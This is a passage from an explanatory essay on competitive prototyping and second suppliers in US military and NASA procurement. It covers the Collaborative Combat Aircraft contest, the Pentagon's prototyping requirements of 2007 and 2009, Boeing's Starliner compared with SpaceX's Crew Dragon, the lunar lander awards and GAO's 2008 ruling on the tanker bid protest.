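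The A-10 attack aircraft, which won a fly-off in 1972, shows how much a production aircraft can differ from its prototype. At its maximum weight, the prototype needed 3,660 feet of runway to take off, within the goal of 4,000. The Air Force made that figure the new goal, but the production aircraft needed 4,850 feet. Cruising speed improved from 281 knots to 342. The A-10's large gun was not ready for the fly-off, and when engineers installed it later, they discovered that its gases entered the engines.

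The buyer can limit this problem by deciding what to test, as the Air Force did with the Lightweight Fighter, and by resisting changes to the design afterward. Both take expertise, because evaluators have to know which missing parts are likely to matter and pilots have to know which maneuvers might expose a weakness. Later rules from the Pentagon and Congress made competing prototypes a normal requirement for major weapons, but evaluators and pilots still need this expertise to judge them.

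### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's latest contest is for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril, a much younger company, to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury, first flew at the end of October.

This time the Air Force chose both firms, clearing their aircraft for production in June 2026 and giving each a contract (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left Anduril's production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its FQ-42A (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to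 help build the aircraft faster. *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026) attributes the move to surging Air Force demand for such drones over the next six years.

Keeping two producers lets the Air Force continue learning about cost and upkeep after the prototype stage. It could not do this with the F-22 because the competing YF-23 was abandoned. The two drones have different designs, though, so a difference in price will be harder to interpret than it was for the two makers of the Tomahawk.

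The Air Force is also holding a separate competition for the software that will fly the drones. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, counts six other companies in that contest, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* mentions three. Separating the two contests lets the Air Force compare software without tying the choice to an airframe. But it awarded the production contracts less than a year after the first flight, while the software competition was still under way, so it committed to building the drones before it knew how well they would fight.

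## The Pentagon's prototyping requirements of 2007 and 2009

In the early 2000s the Pentagon still chose the developers of many weapons from written proposals, and fly-offs like the Joint Strike Fighter's were exceptions. In March 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, reviewed more than 50 major weapons. Only 15 percent had entered development with all their technologies mature, according to Scientific American's *Proactive Prototypes*. Development costs had risen by an average of 1 percent in those programs and 41 percent in the rest. Some of that gap may exist because ambitious weapons are more likely both to need new technology and to go over budget.

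In a memorandum dated September 19, 2007, John Young, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, wrote that officials in many troubled programs had relied largely on "paper proposals that provided inadequate knowledge of technical risk" and a poor basis for estimating costs. As Fast (2014) recounts in *Effectiveness of Competitive Prototyping and Preliminary Design Review Prior to Milestone B*, Young ordered the services to plan and fund all pending and future programs so that "two or more competing teams" would build prototypes before full development. He expected this to expose technical problems, test cost estimates and manufacturing methods, refine the requirements, and get weapons to the troops sooner. One of the first programs he changed was the JAGM air-to-ground missile. Officials had told Alabama lawmakers that they would pick one contractor to develop it, but a few months later they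 decided to pay at least two.

In 1986 a commission led by David Packard recommended building prototypes before full development, and from 1987 the Pentagon required competing prototypes for major weapons where practicable. Congress repealed the law behind that rule in October 1992. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* show that the act that repealed it also created another prototyping requirement, which Congress repealed two years later.

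### Section 203

Congress turned Young's policy into law with the *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009*, signed on May 22 of that year. Section 203, which Wifcon's *Prototyping Requirements for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* reprints, required the plan for each major program to include competing prototypes before "Milestone B", the decision to begin full development. Where a prototype of the whole system was not feasible, firms could build critical subsystems instead. The official in charge of that decision could waive the requirement on only two grounds:

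- Competing prototypes would cost more than they were worth over the weapon's life, counting any improvement in performance and any progress in the technology and design.
- Without a waiver, the Pentagon could not meet critical national security objectives.

Even then, the program had to build a single prototype if security needs allowed it and the expected benefits exceeded the cost. The Pentagon had to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days, and GAO had 60 days to review any waiver based on cost. The Pentagon put these rules into effect in December 2009. In January 2011 Congress amended the section to make clear that prototypes could come from commercial, government or academic sources.

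### How many programs complied

Fast (2016), in *An Assessment of Early Competitive Prototyping for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, identified about 28 programs subject to the requirement. Thirteen built prototypes of some kind, eight received waivers, and seven did neither. Those seven, which included the KC-46 tanker, went straight into full development. Fast suspects that their managers thought this exempted them, though the law contained no such exemption.

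GAO's *Prototyping Has Benefited Acquisition Programs* (2017) gives a more favorable count. Of 22 programs, 17 had built prototypes before full development, 12 of them competitively. The two studies cover somewhat different programs and apply different standards. GAO counted an upgrade to the F-22 as prototyped because its managers had tested subsystems, while Fast found no independent evidence of a prototype.

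The requirement didn't lead to all the prototypes either. Boeing and Raytheon won contracts to build competing versions of the Small Diameter Bomb II, a small guided bomb, in May 2006, more than a year before Young's memo. Fast also counts the F-35, whose prototypes had flown years earlier.

### What happened to costs

Fast compared each program's estimated cost per unit in 2015 with the estimate at the start of full development, after adjusting for inflation. The averages below give every program equal weight.

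| Group | Programs | Programs with cost figures | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built prototypes | 13 | 11 | −5.8% | −21.3% to +3.0% |
| Received a waiver | 8 | 4 | about 0% | −0.7% to +1.2% |
| Did neither | 7 | 7 | +0.9% | −9.6% to +21.2% |

Fast concludes that early competitive prototyping reduced unit costs, but three programs account for most of the difference. The unit cost of the guided bomb fell by 21.3 percent and that of a military truck by 16.2 percent, while that of the control system for GPS satellites, which had no prototype, rose by 21.2 percent. Without those three programs, unit costs fell by an average of 3.0 percent in the programs with prototypes and 2.5 percent in the programs that had neither prototypes nor waivers.

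The figures also depend on the starting estimate. The F-35 appears as a 5.3 percent reduction despite its large cost growth, so the comparison must start from a later estimate than the one made in 2001. The tanker appears as an 8.2 percent reduction because the figures cover what the government expects to pay, which excludes Boeing's losses.

RAND researchers had looked for the same effect in older programs. In 1992 Jeffrey Drezner, who had assembled data on 287 programs, found no statistically significant difference in outcomes between those with prototypes and those without, though other differences between the programs made the results ambiguous. Drezner and Meilinda Huang later reviewed some 30 RAND papers and reports in *On Prototyping* (2009). According to Fast's 2014 paper, they found that the case studies had mixed results, but the statistical studies showed less cost growth when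 officials had used knowledge from prototypes before deciding on full development. They also suggested that changing requirements and unstable budgets might affect a program more than prototyping does.

Young's hope of saving time has less support. In his 2014 paper, Fast examined 89 programs, of which 33 had demonstrated their technology on prototypes and completed an early design review. Unit costs were more likely to have fallen in those 33 programs than in the others, but the 33 were no less likely to fall seriously behind schedule.

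### The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, whose unit cost fell by 16.2 percent, was a truck that the Army and Marine Corps wanted to buy in the tens of thousands. In October 2008 they gave BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin, and a partnership of AM General and General Dynamics contracts worth $239.8 million in total to build and test 24 vehicles and their trailers. Testers drove the trucks long distances and attacked their armor, and military users judged whether the trucks were suitable.

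All three designs performed poorly in soft soil and had trouble accommodating government-supplied equipment. They also fell far short of the reliability goal, an average of 2,400 miles between failures serious enough to interrupt a mission. Because three separate companies had the same problems, the Army had reason to examine its requirements.

The tests also exposed a conflict between requirements. GAO reports that two versions of the vehicle were too heavy to airlift as planned, so officials dropped the requirement to airlift them in extreme conditions. This allowed a heavier truck and, by the Army's estimate, saved $35,000 per vehicle. That is $350 million for every 10,000 vehicles, more than the three prototype contracts cost together.

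Unlike the F-35's demonstrators, these vehicles were complete enough to reveal a weight problem before full development, when officials could still change the requirement cheaply.

But the services raised another requirement during the prototype tests. They now wanted the truck's underside to withstand the same threats as the military's much heavier mine-resistant vehicles. None of the prototypes had been built for this, so the tests could not show whether a truck could meet the new standard.

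The Army learned much less from prototypes in its Integrated Air and Missile Defense program. The work used a generic government design and was limited to showing that the concept was feasible. Program officials told GAO that this was less helpful for making decisions. They could learn little from it about the strengths and weaknesses of the systems that particular firms might build.

Competing prototypes can also lead a firm to offer a design it would otherwise not have proposed. For Space Fence, a large radar that tracks objects in orbit, a contractor demonstrated that a riskier design with a radar 15 percent smaller would work. Officials told GAO that without the demonstration, the contractor would not have proposed the design and they would not have had the confidence to accept it. Officials from 16 of the 17 programs with prototypes said the benefits were worth the cost, though they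 were judging their own programs.

### When a second prototype is worth its price

A second prototype is useful as information only if it might change what the buyer does. Its net value is roughly

$$V = pG - C$$

where *p* is the chance that it changes the decision, *G* is the average gain from the better choice when it does, and *C* is its cost.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Army has paid for one prototype truck and will buy that design unless a rival's proves better. The rival's prototype would cost $100 million. Officials think it has a 20 percent chance of winning, which would save $800 million over the life of the fleet. The second prototype is worth $160 million on average, or $60 million after its cost. If the chance is only 10 percent, the Army loses $20 million on average by paying for it. If the order were a quarter of the size and the saving were $200 million, the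 chance would have to exceed 50 percent for the second prototype to be worth its cost.

*Using the Incremental Commitment Model (ICM) to Help Execute Competitive Prototyping (CP)* (Boehm and Lane, 2008) gives the example of a buyer choosing between two approaches. The bold one has an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $20 million, and the conservative one is certain to gain $20 million. Without more information, the buyer should choose the bold approach, which gains $40 million on average. A perfect test would lead the buyer to switch to the conservative approach half the time and be $40 million better off each time, so the test is worth $20 million.

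Real tests are sometimes wrong. Boehm and Lane consider a $5 million prototype that passes 20 percent of approaches that would fail and rejects 10 percent of those that would succeed. It prevents a failure in 40 percent of all cases, which is worth $16 million on average. But in 5 percent of cases it leads the buyer to give up a good approach, at an average cost of $4 million, so the net benefit is $12 million, or $7 million after paying for the prototype. A $10 million prototype is more accurate and its results are worth $14 million, but that leaves only $4 million after its cost, so the buyer does better with the less accurate one.

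These error rates depend on how the buyer tests. Boehm and Lane warn about "sunny-day demos", which leave out difficult conditions and can make a poor design look sound.

They also suggest starting with several teams and dropping some as the work becomes more expensive. In their example, a contractor gives an impressive demonstration and wins $800 million to build drones that one operator can fly four at a time. The buyer spends $3 billion over 80 months and ends up with one operator per drone. In the alternative approach, the buyer first spends $25 million on four teams and learns within six months that the original goal is out of reach. It then spends $75 million on three teams, $225 million on two and $675 million on the last. It gets the same capability for $1 billion in 42 months.

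The formula leaves out the effect of rivalry on price, which can benefit the buyer even when the tests don't change its choice. The Navy paid three firms to develop prototypes for a new ship radar, and the Pentagon credited the competition with saving more than $100 million. Officials told GAO that having three firms also made the competitors less likely to team up and leave the Navy with only one proposal.

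### Waivers and repeal

To obtain a waiver on grounds of cost, officials had to make much the same calculation for a real weapon. Their estimates of the benefits were strikingly low:

| Program | Cost of competing prototypes | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle | $341 million | $0 |
| Combat Rescue Helicopter | $725 million | $12 million |
| B-2 bomber defensive system | $525 million | $6 million |
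| Presidential helicopter | $3,380 million | $542 million |

An estimate of $0 implies that no test result could lead to a better decision. For the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, the Army planned to modify an existing vehicle and had relaxed its requirements to avoid new technology, so the chance that tests would reveal something unexpected and useful may well have been small. But the Army planned to reimburse the contractor's costs during full development, which suggests that some risk remained. Fast found that GAO questioned cost-reimbursement contracts whenever it reviewed a waiver, because prototypes might have reduced the risk enough for a firm to accept a fixed price.

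GAO generally accepted that the waivers met the legal test but criticized the analysis behind several. In its review of the rescue helicopter, reprinted by HeliHub (2013), GAO questioned the Air Force's method but thought the decision "may still be sound" because the service had reduced risk in other ways. Six of the eight waivers discussed delays of 6 to 60 months, but none appears to have counted those delays among the costs in its comparison.

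A waiver did not always rule out competition at a lower level. The B-2's main contractor held competitions for three parts of the defensive system and had rival firms build prototypes of the antennas.

Congress repealed section 203 in November 2015, through section 822 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. The House committee's report, in Wifcon's *Revision to requirements relating to risk management*, still called competitive prototyping a best practice but said it might not suit every program. Congress replaced the requirement with a preference for competing prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable", or a single prototype if competition is not practicable. A program that builds none has to explain why, but officials no longer need to show that the cost would exceed the benefits, and the law no longer requires GAO to review their reasoning. The preference is now section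 4212 of Title 10 and was still in force in September 2026, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Risk Management and Mitigation in Major Defense Acquisition Programs and Major Systems*.

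## Two contractors for one mission: NASA's Commercial Crew program

Prototype competitions normally end with one winner, but in September 2014 NASA hired two companies to finish developing spacecraft for the same job, carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA valued Boeing's contract, for the Starliner capsule, at up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's, for Crew Dragon, at up to $2.6 billion.

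Both contracts had fixed prices, which NASA paid in installments as each company reached agreed milestones, such as a design review or a test flight. Each contract included at least one test flight with a NASA astronaut aboard. Once NASA had certified a spacecraft as safe for crews, its maker would fly between two and six regular missions. The companies owned the capsules and sold NASA the rides. They also proposed many of the milestones, so they did not run the same tests. SpaceX chose to test its escape system during a launch, while Boeing tested its own from the ground and relied on analysis to predict how it would perform in flight.

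NASA wanted two spacecraft mainly so that it could keep flying astronauts if one had a fault. It had depended on Russia's Soyuz capsule since the last space shuttle flight in 2011 and hoped to end that dependence by 2017.

### The test flights

An uncrewed Crew Dragon docked with the station in March 2019. The next month, the same capsule exploded on a test stand in Florida as SpaceX was about to fire its escape engines. Nobody was hurt. Investigators concluded that a leaking valve had let liquid oxidizer into a helium line, and that the helium had then driven the liquid into a titanium valve hard enough to ignite the valve. SpaceX replaced the valves with seals that stay closed until pressure bursts them. It tested the escape system in flight in January 2020 and launched two astronauts that May. NASA certified the capsule later that year.

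Boeing's first flight, also without a crew, took place in December 2019. Starliner's clock was wrong, so the capsule fired its thrusters at the wrong time and used too much fuel to reach the station. Ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). While Starliner was still in orbit, engineers rechecked the software and corrected a second error, which could have made the discarded propulsion section hit the crew capsule before landing. A joint review by NASA and Boeing examined both coding errors and a loss of communications, and found organizational problems in Boeing's work.

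In August 2021, 13 of the 24 oxidizer valves in Starliner's propulsion system stuck shut before launch. The spacecraft reached the station in May 2022, but three thrusters failed on the way.

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Starliner on June 5, 2024, for a flight of eight to fourteen days. Five thrusters stopped working as the capsule approached the space station, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule's movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the crew docked. NASA and Boeing spent the summer test-firing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. Boeing maintained that Starliner could safely bring the astronauts home, but NASA was not convinced. Starliner landed empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

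| | Boeing Starliner | SpaceX Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum contract value, 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| First flight without a crew | December 2019, did not dock | March 2019, docked |
| First flight with a crew | June 2024 | May 2020 |
| Certified by NASA | not yet | 2020 |
| Regular crewed missions by September 2026 | 0 | 12 |

### Comparing prices and schedules

The simplest information NASA got from hiring a second contractor was a second price. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, put the average cost of a seat at about $90 million on Boeing's Starliner and $55 million on SpaceX's Crew Dragon. NASA was then paying Russia about $84 million a seat, according to GeekWire. Boeing objected that Starliner would also carry cargo equivalent to a fifth passenger. Dividing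 the cost of a mission by five instead of four would lower Boeing's figure to $72 million, still well above SpaceX's.

As with the spy satellites, NASA could not tell from the prices alone whether the more expensive company was inefficient or the cheaper one too optimistic. Once Crew Dragon was carrying astronauts in 2020, NASA knew, unlike the Army with its three faulty trucks, that its requirement was feasible and that Starliner's troubles were probably specific to Boeing.

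The schedules were less useful. Both companies had promised to be ready by 2017 and both were years late, so for a long time neither looked slow compared with the other.

NASA also failed to use the comparison when doing so could have saved money. In 2016 it agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than the contract's fixed prices for four later missions, partly to avoid a gap in flights. The auditors noted that NASA had not asked SpaceX for a solution, although SpaceX had offered shorter production times. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA "Overpaid" Boeing* reports that senior officials believed Boeing could not afford to stay in the program without the higher prices. The auditors questioned $187 million of the extra payment, but NASA vehemently rejected that finding, and Boeing called the negotiations "fair and open" (UPI, 2019). If the officials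 were right about Boeing's finances, NASA was paying to preserve competition, but in that negotiation it gave up the bargaining power that competition was supposed to provide.

### What the fallback was worth

In the summer of 2024, having a second contractor helped NASA mainly by giving it another way to bring Starliner's two astronauts home. SpaceX had no special knowledge of Starliner's thrusters and did not need any. NASA launched the next Crew Dragon with two astronauts instead of four, which left seats for Wilmore and Williams.

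A simple calculation shows why this mattered. Let *p* be the chance that a return on Starliner ends in disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of bringing the crew home another way. NASA should refuse to use Starliner when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that NASA values the loss of the crew at $10 billion. If rearranging a Crew Dragon mission to bring them home costs $100 million, NASA should refuse any risk above 1 percent on Starliner. If there were no Crew Dragon and an improvised rescue cost $1 billion, it should accept a risk of up to 10 percent. Now suppose the engineers' estimates of the risk range from 2 to 8 percent. With a Crew Dragon available, NASA can reject Starliner without settling the disagreement, because every estimate is above 1 percent. Without one, the astronauts would return on Starliner, because every estimate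 is below 10 percent.

The actual decision followed much the same reasoning. Officials said in August 2024 that they could not predict the thrusters' behavior with enough confidence. They did not have to prove that Starliner was dangerous. The empty capsule then landed safely, despite a new thruster failure in the crew module. The astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but one safe landing is weak evidence about a risk of a few percent.

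A fallback also makes information about faults more valuable. Earlier in the program, NASA had no other American spacecraft available, so if it learned of a fault in Starliner, it might delay a flight or buy more Soyuz seats. A 2016 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General found that delays to the program had already led the agency to buy six more seats for $490 million. Once Crew Dragon was flying, NASA could respond to faults in Starliner much more cheaply.

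The two spacecraft can back each other up only if they don't share a weakness. NASA hired several companies to carry cargo, but the two cargo craft now in service, SpaceX's Cargo Dragon and Northrop Grumman's Cygnus, both depend on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, according to NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*. A fault in that rocket could ground both. Starliner flies on a different rocket, the Atlas V, which makes it a better fallback for Crew Dragon than a second capsule on a Falcon 9 would be.

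### How NASA learned what was wrong with Starliner

Almost everything NASA learned about Starliner's specific faults came from flying it and investigating what happened. SpaceX, as a competitor, could not inspect Boeing's design, so it neither found the clock error nor explained the stuck valves.

The thruster investigation was slow even with flight data. In February 2026 the root cause was still unknown, according to Aerospace America. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) describes the explanation engineers had by October. Heat had partly vaporized the oxidizer on its way to the combustion chamber. The heat had also worsened a defect in a valve part called a poppet, whose seals swelled out of place and restricted the flow. When pressure in the thrusters moved outside the software's limits, the capsule stopped using those thrusters. Boeing is adding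 heat barriers, reducing how often the thrusters fire, and redesigning the poppet.

NASA had earlier chances to find this, because thrusters had malfunctioned on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote in a letter to staff, reproduced by NASASpaceflight, that the investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly." In some cases they had identified the wrong immediate cause.

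### Less scrutiny for the familiar contractor

Boeing had decades of experience in human spaceflight, and SpaceX was a newcomer. After Boeing's failed flight of December 2019, NASA officials acknowledged that this difference had affected how they divided their attention. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew program, said in July 2020 that people naturally spend more time on a newer approach, and that NASA had perhaps not spent enough time on Boeing's more traditional way of developing software.

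Six years later, NASA's Inspector General reached a similar conclusion. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (NASA OIG, June 2026) found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's experience and its use of components that had flown before, and had therefore accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA also did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's data from flight-simulator training, so it never fully analyzed the failures that occurred in the simulator. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, including one to secure access to such data.

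These judgments were made after things had gone wrong, and it is easy to find too little scrutiny in a failed program. But Stich's explanation suggests that a second contractor can make a buyer less well informed about the first. NASA had a limited number of software engineers, and Boeing looked like the safe choice next to a company with unfamiliar methods, so it may have received less attention than it would have as the only supplier.

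The contract also limited what NASA could see. An independent team that NASA appointed in 2025 blamed a "limited-touch" approach that left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it. SpaceQ quotes the team's finding that the program's culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor." NASA bought Crew Dragon under the same kind of contract, so the contract alone cannot explain why Starliner did so much worse. One difference is that SpaceX had been flying a cargo capsule to the station since 2012, so NASA had years of flight records from a vehicle related to Crew Dragon but nothing comparable for Starliner.

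### Wanting the second contractor to succeed

The investigators also found that NASA's commitment to having two spacecraft had distorted its judgment of Starliner. When NASA released their report in February 2026, Isaacman said the agency had let the goal of keeping two providers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during the flight and just after it. Witnesses described a widespread belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Disagreements over how to bring Wilmore and Williams home led to unprofessional behavior while they were still in orbit.

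This continued after the landing. The flight's costs were a hundred times the threshold for a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, but NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as one. Concern for the program's reputation influenced the initial decision not to, and the Inspector General also blamed ambiguous reporting rules. The Commercial Crew program initially investigated itself.

Unlike an ordinary buyer comparing two offers, NASA had a strong interest in keeping one of the firms, because losing Boeing would have left it with a single supplier. That gave the officials responsible for judging Boeing's case for Starliner a motive to accept it. Yet in August 2024 NASA's leaders decided against returning the crew on Starliner, so the bias was not strong enough to determine the most important decision. That decision was probably easier because it didn't require canceling Starliner.

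### Would one supplier have been cheaper?

Critics could argue that NASA should have funded only one company. NASA would have paid to develop one capsule instead of two, and extra funding might have brought that capsule into service sooner.

The savings from using SpaceX alone look large in hindsight. The two contracts together were worth up to $6.8 billion for as many as twelve regular missions. SpaceX's contract covered up to six of them for $2.6 billion. Six more SpaceX missions with four seats each would have cost about $1.3 billion at the auditors' estimate of $55 million a seat. NASA could then have had all twelve for roughly $3.9 billion, a saving of $2.9 billion.

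But this assumes that NASA would have picked SpaceX. In 2014 its evaluators rated Boeing's proposal the strongest, so a single award might well have gone to Boeing. By the same calculation, NASA would then have paid $4.2 billion plus about $2.2 billion for the six extra missions, or $6.4 billion in total, only $0.4 billion less than for the two contracts. By late 2026 it would probably still have been buying seats from Russia. Boeing might have done better with more money and all of NASA's attention, but it already had the larger contract and could not get Starliner certified.

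Having two contracts did not hold down NASA's prices for long, because a company that cannot fly puts little pressure on its rival's price. In 2022, with Starliner grounded, NASA bought five more Crew Dragon missions without competition for about $1.4 billion. That is roughly $70 million a seat, compared with the earlier estimate of $55 million, though inflation accounts for part of the increase.

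A second contractor may also drop out. In 2022 NASA gave Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace contracts to compete to provide new spacesuits. Collins could not meet the schedule for a demonstration at the station, and in 2024 NASA and Collins agreed to end the company's work, which left a single supplier, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

### Starliner in late 2026

Boeing now plans to fly Starliner again, with cargo, in January 2027 instead of December. Astronauts will not fly on it until 2028. NASA expects to spend another $359 million on upgrades and on certifying a new rocket, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). The Atlas V is out of production, and the six that remain for Starliner contain parts that age.

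Meanwhile, NASA has kept buying from SpaceX. In May 2026 it published a justification for buying up to six more Crew Dragon missions without competition, and it ordered three of them at once. It had already spent $17 million to bring SpaceX flights forward so they could cover for Starliner. The Inspector General also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing for missions that may never fly.

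NASA may now need Starliner in case SpaceX leaves the business, as well as in case a fault grounds Crew Dragon. SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon by 2030 and concentrate on Starship, its much larger rocket and spacecraft, which is too big to dock with the station. But NASA will again be judging a spacecraft that it badly wants to succeed, and it has fewer people to do it. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's largest projects, reports that NASA cut its civil service workforce by nearly 22 percent in 2025.

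### The lunar lander

NASA also meant to buy two spacecraft for landing astronauts on the Moon. In April 2021 it chose only SpaceX, for about $2.9 billion, because Congress had provided roughly a quarter of the money NASA had requested for that year. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, had asked for $6.0 billion, and Dynetics, an engineering firm in Alabama, for $9.1 billion.

In July 2021, GAO rejected protests from both losing companies, ruling that NASA had reserved the right to make one award, several or none, and that its evaluation was reasonable. GAO found that NASA had waived one requirement for SpaceX, but concluded that this had not harmed the other bidders' chances. Blue Origin then sued, and lost that November.

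During the dispute, Blue Origin publicly attacked SpaceX's plan, which uses a version of Starship, for needing many launches to refuel the lander in space. GAO's published decision put the total at 16 launches for one landing. NASA already had that figure from SpaceX's proposal, so Congress and the public learned more from the criticism than NASA did. NASA learned more about Blue Origin's price when Bezos offered, just before GAO ruled, to waive up to $2 billion in payments, a concession that was not in the company's original bid.

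In May 2023 NASA hired Blue Origin after all, for $3.4 billion, to build a lander for a later mission. The design and requirements were different, and Blue Origin said it would spend more than $3.4 billion of its own money on the project. The lower price therefore does not show that the lander had become cheaper to build.

NASA then used the second company to put pressure on the first. In October 2025 its acting administrator, Sean Duffy, said that SpaceX was behind schedule and that he would open the first landing to competition. Both companies responded with faster plans. In February 2026 Isaacman announced a redesigned program with a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing, which NASA now plans for 2028. An audit the following month praised NASA's approach to contracting, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. But the auditors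 were concerned that the landers' uncrewed test flights would differ too much from the real missions, and that NASA was not making sure astronauts could control Starship manually. The Inspector General, not Blue Origin, documented these concerns, although Blue Origin had a strong commercial interest in finding faults in Starship.

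## Losing bidders as critics of the buyer

Blue Origin's complaint about the lunar lander was a bid protest. In American government purchasing, a protest is a losing firm's main chance to challenge the buyer's decision after its lawyers have read the buyer's files. Firms can protest to the agency or to the Court of Federal Claims, but most go to GAO. Gordon (2008) testified in *Air Force Procurement* that GAO has decided protests since the 1920s.

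### How a protest works

A losing firm first asks for a debriefing, at which officials explain how they rated its proposal and, in general terms, why they chose another. They do not compare the two proposals point by point. Where the rules require a debriefing, the firm must wait until afterward to protest the evaluation, even if officials have already told it about a judgment it disputes.

If the firm files in time, generally within ten days of the award or five days of a required debriefing, the agency must suspend the new contract until GAO rules, unless a senior official finds that the work can't wait. The agency hands over its record, including the evaluators' findings and the memorandum explaining the choice. The winner may join the case to defend its award.

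The record of a bid protest contains the winner's design and prices, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO) issues a protective order. Only lawyers whom GAO has admitted under the order, and sometimes outside experts they hire, may read the protected material. They may not share it with the losing bidder, including its engineers.

GAO must rule within 100 days. It upholds, or "sustains", a protest only if the agency broke the law or departed from its stated criteria, and the error hurt the protester's chances. GAO rejected Blue Origin's objection to the requirement that NASA had waived for SpaceX because it did not find that the waiver had hurt Blue Origin's chances. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. In November 2026, GAO reported that agencies had fully implemented all its protest recommendations in the past fiscal year.

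### The tanker protest of 2008

On February 29, 2008, the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman over Boeing to build its new refueling tanker. It planned to buy up to 179, starting with a contract for up to 80. The deal was worth an estimated $108 billion over 25 years, according to the Seattle Times' *Boeing tanker 'back in the game' after GAO backs company's protest* (2008). Northrop's tanker was a modified Airbus A330, and Boeing's was a modified 767, a smaller airliner.

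The Air Force's request had explained in detail how it would choose. GAO's decision in the case, *The Boeing Company* (2008), describes nine key performance parameters, each with a minimum that the tanker had to meet. Some also had a higher "objective", and a firm could earn credit for exceeding the minimum but not for exceeding the objective. Key attributes ranked below the parameters, and many other desired features ranked below those. Firms could leave out either, though the Air Force wanted as many as possible. Cost counted for less than the tanker's capability, the risk in the proposal or the firm's past performance.

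Boeing filed its protest on March 11 and added to it seven times, eventually raising more than 20 main challenges to the technical and cost evaluations, the Air Force's discussions with the bidders, and the final decision. It did not allege bias or deliberate wrongdoing, and GAO saw no evidence of either. After reading a large record and questioning 11 Air Force witnesses at a five-day hearing, GAO ruled on June 18, a day before its deadline. It rejected many of Boeing's challenges but sustained the protest on seven grounds.

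The Air Force had not applied its own ranking of the requirements. Many of Boeing's advantages came from features ranked higher in the request than those behind Northrop's advantages, and Boeing offered far more of the optional features. The record did not show that officials had given Boeing credit for either. They had also counted as a key advantage for Northrop that its tanker exceeded the objective for fuel delivered at a given distance by more than Boeing's did, although the request allowed no credit for exceeding that objective.

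Another error concerned whether Northrop's tanker could meet the requirement to refuel all the Air Force's compatible fixed-wing aircraft using current procedures. Under those procedures, both pilots adjust to specified speeds if the approaching aircraft overruns the tanker. The Air Force had twice told Northrop that its tanker's maximum operating speed was too low to do this with some aircraft. Northrop promised a solution, but GAO found nothing in the record to show that the Air Force had reasonably concluded it would work. The Air Force had also failed to evaluate properly whether the tanker could accelerate away in an emergency. The buyer's own experts had raised the concern about speed before Boeing protested, and the protest revealed that they had stopped pursuing it without getting a good answer.

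GAO also found that the Air Force had treated the bidders unequally. Officials told Boeing that it had fully met an objective for operational utility. They later decided that it had not, but didn't tell Boeing, and they kept discussing the same objective with Northrop. They also excused Northrop from a firm requirement to help the Air Force set up its own major maintenance within two years of the first full-rate production aircraft. Northrop had refused to commit to that deadline despite several reminders, but officials recorded the missing commitment as an "administrative oversight."

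The last two errors were in the cost estimates. The Air Force had invented a set of typical bases to compare the new construction each tanker would require, but it could not justify the plan and had not accounted for what each firm actually proposed. During the case it conceded four other mistakes in its construction costs. It had also raised its estimate of Boeing's one-time engineering costs because Boeing had not supported its figures. GAO agreed that the weak support made the figures risky, but the Air Force had never found them unrealistically low. The simulation it used to calculate the increase relied on the cost growth of entire weapons programs, which may have little to do with the cost of modifying an airliner. Once these errors were corrected, the estimated lifetime cost of Boeing's tanker went from higher than Northrop's to lower.

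The Air Force conceded these four mistakes even though it had strong reason to defend its numbers. They are good evidence that a hostile reader can find errors that a large team of evaluators has missed.

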